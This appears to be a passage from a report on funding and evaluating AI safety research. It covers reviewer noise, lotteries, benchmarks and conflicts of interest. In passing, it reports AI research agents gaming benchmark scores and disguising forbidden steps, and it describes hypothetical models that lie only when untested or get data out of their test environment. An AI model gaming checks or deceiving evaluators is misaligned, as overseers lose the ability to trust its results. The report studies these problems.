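The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Consistency did not clearly change between the experiments, even though the conference grew more than fivefold. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of noise from ICLR's ordinary review records. Its simulation of two committees matches the 23.0% disagreement rate that NeurIPS measured in 2021, which suggests that a funder with several scores per proposal could estimate the noise in its own reviews without running a full experiment.

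Decisions become more arbitrary as selection becomes stricter. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and agreed on only three.

Reviewers are better at recognising weak work than strong work. Cortes and Lawrence found that scores did not predict later citations among 414 accepted papers from 2014, but did predict them among the rejected papers they could trace. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer grant applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is due to chance, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

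The NeurIPS results probably transfer fairly well to AI safety funding, because many of the same people write and review in both. If anything, they may overstate how much funding reviewers would agree. NeurIPS reviewers judged finished papers with results, while a funder has to judge a plan. AI safety calls are also far more selective. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applicants, while NeurIPS accepts about 25% of papers. If two panels each funded the top 7.5% of the same proposals, and their average scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.56, they would share only about a third of their winners.

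No AI safety funder seems to have published a test of this kind, though it would take little extra work. If the Alignment Project had sent 80 of its 800 expressions of interest to a second set of reviewers, the first stage would have taken about 10% more reading.

### How many reviewers are enough

Adding reviewers improves reliability because their individual errors partly cancel. Suppose that a share r of the variation in single scores reflects real differences between proposals, and the remaining 1 − r is error. Averaging k independent reviewers leaves the real differences untouched and divides the variance of the error by k. The reliability R of the average is therefore

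R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of several reviewers' average score. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, five reach 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, and seven reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The four Norwegian funders, whose single reviews were less reliable, would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

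These figures hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent, and reviewers from the same school of thought tend to make the same errors. Reviewers who all believe that interpretability is the most promising route to safety, for example, will overrate the same proposals. Their agreement counts as evidence of quality in the formula, although part of it reflects shared taste.

Suppose the agreement between single reviewers is still 0.3, but only 0.2 of this comes from the proposals' quality and the other 0.1 comes from shared taste. Averaging scores reduces individual errors but not the effect of shared taste. The table shows the share of the variation in average scores that reflects quality.

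| Reviewers | All errors independent | One-third of agreement is shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If reviewers share the same taste, quality can account for at most 0.67 of the variation in their average score, however many reviewers there are. Five reviewers from five different schools would do better than five from the same school. They would agree less with one another (0.2 instead of 0.3), but their biases would partly cancel, and quality would account for 0.56 of the variation in their average. A funder that picked the panel with higher agreement would therefore get the worse one. Cortes and Lawrence give an extreme example in which two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

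In AI safety, the people best qualified to judge a proposal often know the applicant, and may have trained or worked together. This familiarity can be useful. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, an online discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants, one participant noticed that most of the independent researchers the fund had supported in two rounds had little or no online presence. Someone who had worked with them could judge their ability far better than a stranger.

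But familiarity also helps applicants who belong to the right circles, and two reviewers who heard the same colleague praise an applicant are not giving independent opinions. A funder can ask people who know the applicant for specific facts, such as whether the applicant finished an earlier project, and leave the scoring to others. Recusal protects fairness but leaves fewer reviewers in an already small pool.

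Reviewers from neighbouring fields can fill some of the places on a review panel. If each has a reliability of only 0.2, five of them together reach 0.56, the same as three specialists at 0.3 each. They are also less likely to share the specialists' assumptions. But they may miss a technical flaw that any specialist would see, so it is probably best to have one or two specialists check soundness and a more varied group judge importance.

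### Drawing lots

If reviewers cannot reliably rank the proposals near the funding line, a funder can choose among them at random. The European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used such partial lotteries, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Most set a minimum standard and draw at random from all the proposals above it.

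That simple design can fund a weaker proposal over a clearly better one. If grantmaking.ai had drawn lots among its 91 endorsed projects for its 33 grants, the best project would have had only a 36% chance of funding. If it had first funded ten clear favourites, each of the other 81 would have had a 28% chance of getting one of the remaining 23 grants. Swiss researchers have proposed a design like the second, which draws lots only among proposals whose scores are too uncertain to separate them.

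Some evidence from practice is encouraging. Wang reports that applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured randomisation by about two to one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study that associated a lottery held before peer review in a German programme with greater representation of women and lower estimated costs. Neither finding shows whether projects chosen by lottery produce better research than those a panel would have chosen.

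Wang's data are a reason to limit lotteries to proposals with nearly tied scores. Among the rejected ICLR papers, choosing by average score gave better citation results than drawing at random, so even scores below the acceptance line contained useful information. A lottery that ignores this information lowers the expected quality of the winners. A lottery among near-ties loses little, saves reviewers from arguing over differences they cannot measure, and makes it harder for them to favour friends.

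In AI safety, a draw should come only after someone has checked the proposals for danger and removed any that could do harm.

### Applications and reviews written by AI

AI models can now write a fluent research proposal in minutes, so polished writing is no longer evidence that an applicant spent time on a plan. Applicants can also apply to every open call with little effort. If applications double and reviewers' hours stay the same, each application gets half as much attention.

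Coefficient Giving has responded by screening applications to Project Tailwind, which it launched in September 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations. Manifund reports that the programme automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated. This saves staff time but selects on wording rather than on the quality of the idea. It could reject a strong founder who used a model to improve their English and let through a weak applicant who edited the text more carefully.

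Funders could rely more on track record instead, since reviewers agree about it most. That would favour established researchers, but funders want to bring new people into the field. A short interview or a small paid trial task gives newcomers a better chance, and both are harder to fake with a model's help. Neither is practical for 800 applicants, so they make most sense after the first stage.

AI models can also review. *Review Arcade* (2026), which studies whether AI reviews match human ones and whether authors can game them, cites a large pilot of AI-assisted review at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *APRES* (2026) ran a version of the NeurIPS consistency experiments with committees of AI reviewers and found that they could be significantly more consistent than human committees. But committees built from different families of models sometimes agreed less than a random baseline. Models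 from a single family may therefore agree partly because of shared tendencies, which averaging their reviews cannot remove.

Bao and colleagues compared AI judgements with those of the scientists in their survey. They tested three general models, and none produced ratings that correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The survey also covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

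A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, pairs of human conference reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time, though that figure comes from different people judging different work. Training a model this way also teaches it the scientists' preference for ideas like their own.

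If AI safety funders all used the same model to review proposals, they would share its mistakes. They can reduce this risk by giving AI reviewers narrow tasks, such as checking a budget, finding earlier work or listing possible flaws in a method. Human reviewers can record a score before reading the model's comments, then use the comments to catch mistakes. The funder can later check how often the comments changed the score and whether the changes were right.

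## Judging research after it is done

A finished project is easier to judge than a proposal because there are results to check. But funders of AI safety research want to reduce harm that may lie years ahead or never come. If a research programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, a catastrophe is unlikely with or without the programme, so nobody could tell from the absence of one whether the money helped.

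UK AISI warns that as AI systems become more capable, methods that work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". Suppose a team trains a small model to stop lying in tests. A more capable model with the same training might learn to recognise the tests and lie only elsewhere. The team's finding would still be correct, but its value depends on whether the training works on models nobody has built yet. Funders therefore rely on substitute measures they can observe sooner.

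### What the usual measures record

Acceptance at a conference or journal means that a few reviewers found a paper sound and interesting. One acceptance is weak evidence of quality, as NeurIPS showed in experiments where two committees reviewed the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. Reviewers may also undervalue a negative result that would save other safety teams a year of work.

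Much AI safety research appears first on public forums such as LessWrong, where readers vote and comment within hours. Votes show what regular readers like, and well-known authors get more of them. LessWrong also reviews older posts every year to find those with lasting value. According to an automated notice, a 2023 post by Orpheus16 would become eligible for this review at the end of 2024. The delay gives readers time to see which ideas proved useful, but the judges still come from the same community.

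To test whether a result is real, a second team repeats the experiment, ideally with its own code and on other models. A result can replicate and still be unimportant. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, but experts firmly rejected the papers. A failed replication can also mislead, for instance if a company has changed the model since the first team studied it.

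Citations measure attention from other researchers, who may cite a paper to criticise it or to use its data. Citations take years to build up, and a company with hundreds of researchers can raise its own count by citing its own papers. Confidential security work may get none.

Adoption by developers is closer to what funders want, because a safety method changes real systems only if someone uses it. But developers also adopt methods for commercial reasons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread partly because it made chatbots more useful, so its wide use doesn't show how much harm it prevented. Developers may also leave an effective safeguard unused because it slows a product down.

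### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that gives each model a score. Benchmarks are quick and cheap, and let a funder compare methods directly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation across the twelve tests. They then calculated how closely the models' order by capability matched their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of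 the results, with higher scores always meaning safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
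| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks behaved much like extra capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general ability and the computing power used in training. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and warn that researchers may do this to appeal to grantmakers.

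The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject being measured. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always claims 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always claims 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the score also depends on accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with Brier scores and a 20.1% correlation with a measure of calibration error alone.

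The individual percentages are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 33% would have a 95% interval from about −6% to 64%. Many belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low when it is below 40%, and results near that threshold are less reliable than very high or very low ones.

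*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI developers competing for customers and funding over 40 rounds. Moving from public to private test questions narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. This fits the worry that scores stop measuring what people care about once developers aim for them, though a simulation can only suggest what might happen in a real market.

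By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, improved safety scores on fixed models while largely preserving their scores on three capability tests. Safety scores can therefore rise without capability gains when experimenters hold the model fixed. Ren and colleagues had considered this control as a remedy but thought it too weak, because researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. Neither 2026 study repeats Ren and colleagues' correlation analysis on current models.

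A funder should credit a grantee only for improvement beyond what better models would have brought anyway. Suppose a developer's score rises from 60 to 75 with its new model, and other companies' models of similar capability average 73. Only about 2 of the 15 points could be due to the developer's own safety work. A cleaner test is to compare the same model with and without the grantee's method.

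Work on a safety property may be valuable even if that property improves with capability. If a grant reduces false medical advice a year sooner than more capable models would have, it prevents a year of harm. But the case for funding is usually stronger when a problem gets worse as models improve, as sycophancy did in the 2024 data. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too.

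### Two studies of AI agents as researchers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could answer open-ended questions, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

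An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, time on specialised chips and access to the web. It could not see the human researchers' answers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The scores were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their scientific judgement was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

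AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the experts later raised, and the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Since neither paper was good, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced similar failures, and the team released its expert reviews so others can check the judgements.

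Chen and colleagues gave agents a much more measurable task. Their agents, also running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one chip and tested the result on three to five benchmarks.

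The score for each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method closed:

closed share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the distance to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't make up for ignoring one test by doing very well on another. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general ability.

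For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. If 150 useless methods each had a random error in its score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still appear to gain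 about 5 points. Results on the unseen benchmark show that the agents' gains were more than luck, but the comparison with humans is still unfair.

The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated benchmark data or disguised a forbidden step. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cheating afterwards, so whatever led the agents to a trick may also have led the checker to miss it. Anthropic makes the model and employs some of the researchers, which is a reason for an outside team to repeat the work.

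Together, the studies suggest that agents can already be useful when success is well defined, but struggle when defining it is part of the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also report that agents beat human researchers on the measurable problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to measurable failures, but their blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which a busy funder could easily read as a claim about alignment in general.

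### When results cost less than checks

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960 excluding chips, or about $6 for each of 150 methods. If an expert needed four hours to check one method properly, checking all 150 at $150 an hour would cost $90,000.

When papers are easy to produce, acceptance also becomes weaker evidence that a paper is good. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. If 30% of submissions are good, about 77% of the accepted papers will be good. If AI agents submit so many bad papers that only 2% of submissions are good, that share falls to about 14%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer could submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.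 A funder should therefore ask how many attempts came before a success.

For measurable problems, trustworthy tests may become the scarce resource. Chen and colleagues found that agents working towards only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalised. They also found that 30 runs given a human idea as a starting point did about as well as 30 runs without one. Grants for new benchmarks, secret test questions and independent reruns may therefore do more good than grants for another list of ideas to try. Secret tests need to be replaced regularly because researchers learn something about them each time they see a score.

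Open-ended research needs expert judgement, which is much harder to scale. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because detailed grading takes experts days. Funders could budget for that time when they make a grant, for example by setting aside 10% of it to pay an outside team to examine the main result. If they wait until the papers arrive, qualified reviewers may already be busy.

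### Reviewing past grants

Grant reports often describe what a funder paid for but not what resulted. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), lists $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, and $72,000 for a retreat for winners of an alignment research contest. These details let outsiders look for results. A retrospective would report those results and compare them with what the fund had expected.

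Funders have published some evidence about their own decisions. Coefficient Giving has admitted to blind spots, but that is a judgement about strategy. SFF has published figures on its Speculators' early grants, but these show agreement among people choosing grants, before most of the projects had time to produce results.

A useful review starts with a forecast that the funder writes down before paying out the grant, such as a 60% chance that another team will be using the grantee's tool within two years. Later, someone who didn't choose the grant checks what happened. Reviewing a random sample keeps a funder from remembering only its successes. The Long-Term Future Fund could manage a sample of 80 grants, about a tenth of its total.

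Even an accurate list of successes doesn't show what the money caused. The contest winners at the retreat had already proved their ability, so many would probably have done good work without it. Comparing them with researchers in general would credit the retreat with their talent. It would be fairer to compare grant recipients with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Assessors should search equally hard for both groups' later work and, if possible, judge it without knowing who received money.

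The Alignment Project could compare the 60 projects it funded with the 41 it shortlisted but rejected. Suppose 27 of the funded projects (45%) and 12 of the rejected ones (29%) later produced something valuable. The difference would be 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 35. One round is therefore too small to show a moderate effect reliably, and several funders would need to pool their data. The funded group also probably started out stronger, since the panel chose it. A lottery among nearly tied proposals would remove this bias because chance alone would decide which ones were funded.

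Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. This makes comparing them with grantees a more realistic test of a single funder's effect, since its grantees might also have found other support. The comparison is less useful for measuring the value of funding to the field as a whole, because both groups may have been funded.

### Paying for results

Retroactive funders decide what to pay for after the work is finished. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages for Lightcone Infrastructure, combines this approach with ordinary grants. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct, redirect or shut it down. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, split roughly equally between grants and prizes.

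Manifund reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund had paid $75,000 in prizes by 1 November ($27,000 in July and $48,000 in September) and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. Researchers don't need to apply. Harms looks for good work himself and accepts suggestions, and the same work can win again in later years. In the discussion under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he says he has set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility, which should reassure researchers that they don't have to agree with him to win.

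With prizes, the funder doesn't have to guess whether a team can carry out its plan. Prizes also reward people the funder had never heard of and save them from writing applications. But Harms still has to judge the work within months, long before anyone knows whether it will help with more advanced systems. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* says that he is the fund's only manager and new to grantmaking, so the decisions depend heavily on one person's view of the subject.

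According to the announcement, prizes can buy more research effort per dollar than grants. This is plausible, partly because entrants who don't win work unpaid. AI Alignment Awards, an earlier contest that covered corrigibility, received 118 submissions and awarded prizes to 12. However, a prize can only motivate research that people start after they hear about it. Prize money for a paper from earlier in the year can support its author's next project, but it can't have motivated the paper.

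Researchers need to pay rent before they have results. Suppose a project costs $15,000 in living expenses and has a 10% chance of winning a $20,000 prize. The prize is worth $2,000 on average, so only someone with savings or another salary can easily take the risk. The fund says it would like to encourage investors to pay researchers upfront in return for a share of any prize. But at a 10% chance of winning, the prize would have to be at least $150,000 for an investor to break even, which is more than the roughly $135,000 the fund hopes to give in prizes in all of 2026.

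The fund offers grants up front and prizes later for work that turns out well. It expected a typical grant to be $5,000 to $35,000, enough to begin a project. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports more than 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million. The fund could give $132,000, which it divided among eight applicants. Harms thought many more deserved money and advised many of them to apply again through Lightcone Commons.

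Prizes suit organisations that can already pay their own costs. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers. According to Manifund, independent supervisors would oversee the inspections, and staff from competing companies would assist. Inspectors would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI system getting data out of its isolated test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million and has offered another $5 million if other funders add $10 million.

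Inspections are a good use for a prize because it is easier to verify that an inspection took place than that a theory of corrigibility reduced risk. Ensuring quality is harder, since a company could invite a friendly rival who makes a short visit and finds nothing. SFF could guard against this by paying only if the supervisors chose what to examine and could publish their main findings. The money alone is unlikely to persuade companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though it could matter to the independent supervisors. SFF will also consider grants for planned inspections, so a supervisor without reserves wouldn't have to wait for the prize to pay its staff.

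## What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty, could sway a judgement that should serve another purpose. For example, SFF wants to encourage inspections in which staff from one frontier developer would help examine another's systems. These staff would know where to look, but their employer would gain if the rival appeared careless.

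A conflict of interest depends on a person's situation, not on how they behave. A judge assigned to her sister's lawsuit has a conflict before she hears any evidence, and she still has one if she rules against her sister. A reviewer with no stake can still be careless or prejudiced. Knowing whether someone has a conflict is therefore not enough to tell whether their judgement is right.

Whether a tie creates a conflict of interest depends on the judgement being made. A foundation officer married to an Anthropic executive has no conflict over a grant for malaria nets, but has an obvious one over a grant to compare Anthropic's safeguards with OpenAI's. The conflict is more serious when the stake is large and the person has a lot of discretion. Someone with one vote among twelve on a panel with fixed criteria has less opportunity to favour their own interests than someone who controls a regranting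 budget alone.

Some definitions also cover appearances. In a June draft of the terms for its scientific panel on AI, the UN (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A perceived conflict is one that outsiders could reasonably suspect, even if the interest is too small to matter. In its final resolution, the UN General Assembly (2025) dropped the three adjectives but required candidates to disclose conflicts, and to keep doing so after they are appointed.

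### Money, institutions, people and ideas

The resolution lists financial, professional and personal interests. For AI safety research, it helps to add intellectual interests and to treat professional interests mainly as loyalty to an institution.

| Kind of interest | Example | Why it is hard to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | A donor owns shares in a developer that a grantee will test | The stake can grow many times over after the donor discloses it |
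| Institutional | An adviser to a fund leads an organisation that applies to it | The adviser may gain nothing personally |
| Personal | A grantmaker is married to a developer's executive, or shares a house with an applicant | Public records rarely show it |
| Intellectual | A reviewer built a career on the method that a proposal criticises | Most experts have some interest of this kind |

A sensible test for a conflict of interest is whether a reviewer would lose something specific, such as a reputation or a position, if the judgement went one way. A researcher whose best-known method is under test probably would. Merely holding an opinion shouldn't count, because a funder could then use only reviewers who knew nothing about the subject. Instead, the funder can put reviewers with opposing views on the same panel.

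Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. A panel member who has spent years warning that AI could escape human control may find this definition natural, while one who studies companies' decisions may not. Holding either view is not in itself a conflict of interest, and a panel of 40 can include both kinds of member.

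### The case against company money

The argument that company money distorts AI safety research has three premises:

1. A company gains from some research conclusions and loses from others.
2. Its money can influence research through the choice of topics, hiring, access to models or researchers' self-censorship.
3. Nothing else offsets that influence.

If all three are true, research that companies pay for will tend to favour them even when every researcher is honest.

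The claim that companies have something to gain is well supported. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) cite lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. A study confirming such an effect would be expensive for any company with a similar product.

But a developer also loses when its own model fails, so it has reason to want accurate research, at least in private. Unlike a tobacco company, it can even profit from alarming results, because evidence that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model and can support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. The company therefore still has a stake in the results, even though the direction of any bias is hard to predict. Its interests diverge most from the public's when the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers or would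 come years later, and much AI safety research is about such harms.

Influence is harder to demonstrate. Researchers at companies may work on topics that suit their employers because they joined to work on those topics, and because the companies have the most advanced models. In that case, the companies' money supports the researchers' existing interests without changing them.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain how a company can shape a field without changing anyone's mind. In "industrial selection", the company funds honest researchers whose methods already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose half of all research groups use a test that finds a serious flaw in 60% of models, and the other half use an equally respectable test that finds such a flaw in 20%. With equal funding, studies report a flaw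 40% of the time. If company grants raise the second test's share of the studies to 80%, that figure falls to 28%, even though no group has changed its method or hidden a result.

Several checks offset some of the companies' influence on AI safety research. Foundations and governments pay for a great deal of the research, rival developers have reason to expose one another's weaknesses, and any competent group can repeat an experiment on a model that is free to download. These checks are much weaker for products in use because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, only the companies hold the logs of users' conversations, the reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust the models. A foundation that pays someone to repeat a study can't supply this data if a company refuses to share it.

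This concentration of access and expertise is also the best reason to accept work from people with conflicts. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders with limited access find 30% of a model's serious flaws and publish all of them, while researchers with company ties and full access find 80%. The public learns about more flaws from the tied researchers as long as they publish more than 37.5% of what they find. People who would exclude company-funded researchers must believe either that these researchers withhold a lot or that outsiders can find most of the flaws anyway. The company usually controls what its staff publish, so outsiders cannot easily measure how much the staff withhold.

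### Skewed agendas and false findings

If a company pays for ten studies of jailbreaks and none of chatbots' effects on teenagers, it skews the research agenda, even if all ten are accurate. Another funder can correct this by paying for the missing work. If one of the ten studies is wrong, somebody has to find the error, usually by repeating the study.

Medicine has the best evidence that sponsorship is associated with different findings. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and drew favourable conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). If 50% of the independent studies of a treatment had favourable results,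 a 27% relative increase would mean that about 64% of the sponsored studies did.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). A careful referee would probably have missed whatever caused the difference. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished. It may also choose to test drugs with better prospects, in which case some of the difference is not bias.

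AI developers could use the same techniques in safety research, for example by comparing a new safeguard with an outdated one or publishing only the tests that went well. But the 27% figure can't be applied to AI, because a drug trial has a fairly clear favourable outcome, while a developer may benefit from either a reassuring or a frightening result.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how accurate data can produce a slanted picture. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted results as significant at p < 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) Joint research on the 2020 American election used a stricter approach. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of comparisons,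 this rose to 0.076, and the researchers did not treat the effect as significant, although it would have met the standard used for well-being.

Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, so the election researchers may have chosen the right standard. But research becomes slanted when it tests for a company's benefits less strictly than for its harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose their examples to support an argument, and most of them concern social media. The examples show that such a slant is possible, but not how common it is in AI research.

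Evidence on how funding affects research agendas is more relevant here. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of that research was sound, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The companies could then cite this funding in court as evidence of their generosity.

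Abdalla and Abdalla looked at technology companies' involvement in funding and organising academic events. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, had taken money from such companies every year. These findings show that companies had opportunities to influence research, but not that anyone's conclusions changed. Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim about the companies' intent, because the tobacco companies' motives came out only through lawsuits. The study also predates the rapid growth of chatbots and AI safety funding.

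Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They then searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with these subjects, but the share of university papers was also low, at 6%.

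Universities have nearly the same gap, so commercial interest can't be the main reason for it. Missing data could explain part of the gap, since academics can't see how people use a company's chatbot. Research on bias in models' answers is better evidence that companies and universities have different priorities, because only universities were still paying attention to bias by the end of the period.

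The study has weaknesses that bias its results in different directions. It sorts papers by the authors' employer rather than by funder, so a Stanford group's work on a Google grant counts as university research, which may hide some company influence. It also leaves out system cards, the reports that developers publish about particular models, and so misses some of the companies' work on these risks.

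Strauss and colleagues disclose support from three foundations, including the Omidyar Network. These funders deserve the same scrutiny, because a foundation that wants closer oversight of technology companies also has a preferred conclusion. Google once questioned research critical of it on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, funded the group that produced the research. Abdalla and Abdalla agree that a funder's interests are a reason to question research, and they apply that principle to Google as a funder.

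Nobody seems to have repeated the Cochrane comparison for AI safety by checking whether results differ by funder across many studies of similar systems. For now, there is moderate evidence that company involvement affects which questions researchers ask, but very little on whether it makes their answers less accurate.

### Funders with ties to Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million and was announced in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Their money now supports SFF, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, so several of the field's main private funders are backed by people who invested in a company their grantees study.

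Coefficient Giving also had a family tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it as Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed an earlier form of this tie in 2017, on the page for its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky was then engaged to Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. Both men also advised Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant arrangement. The disclosure was unusually frank, but readers couldn't tell from it whether Open Philanthropy would have made the grant without these ties.

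Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic the following year, so he no longer takes part in Open Philanthropy's grant decisions. Former colleagues might still hesitate to fund work that would embarrass him, though no one has documented this.

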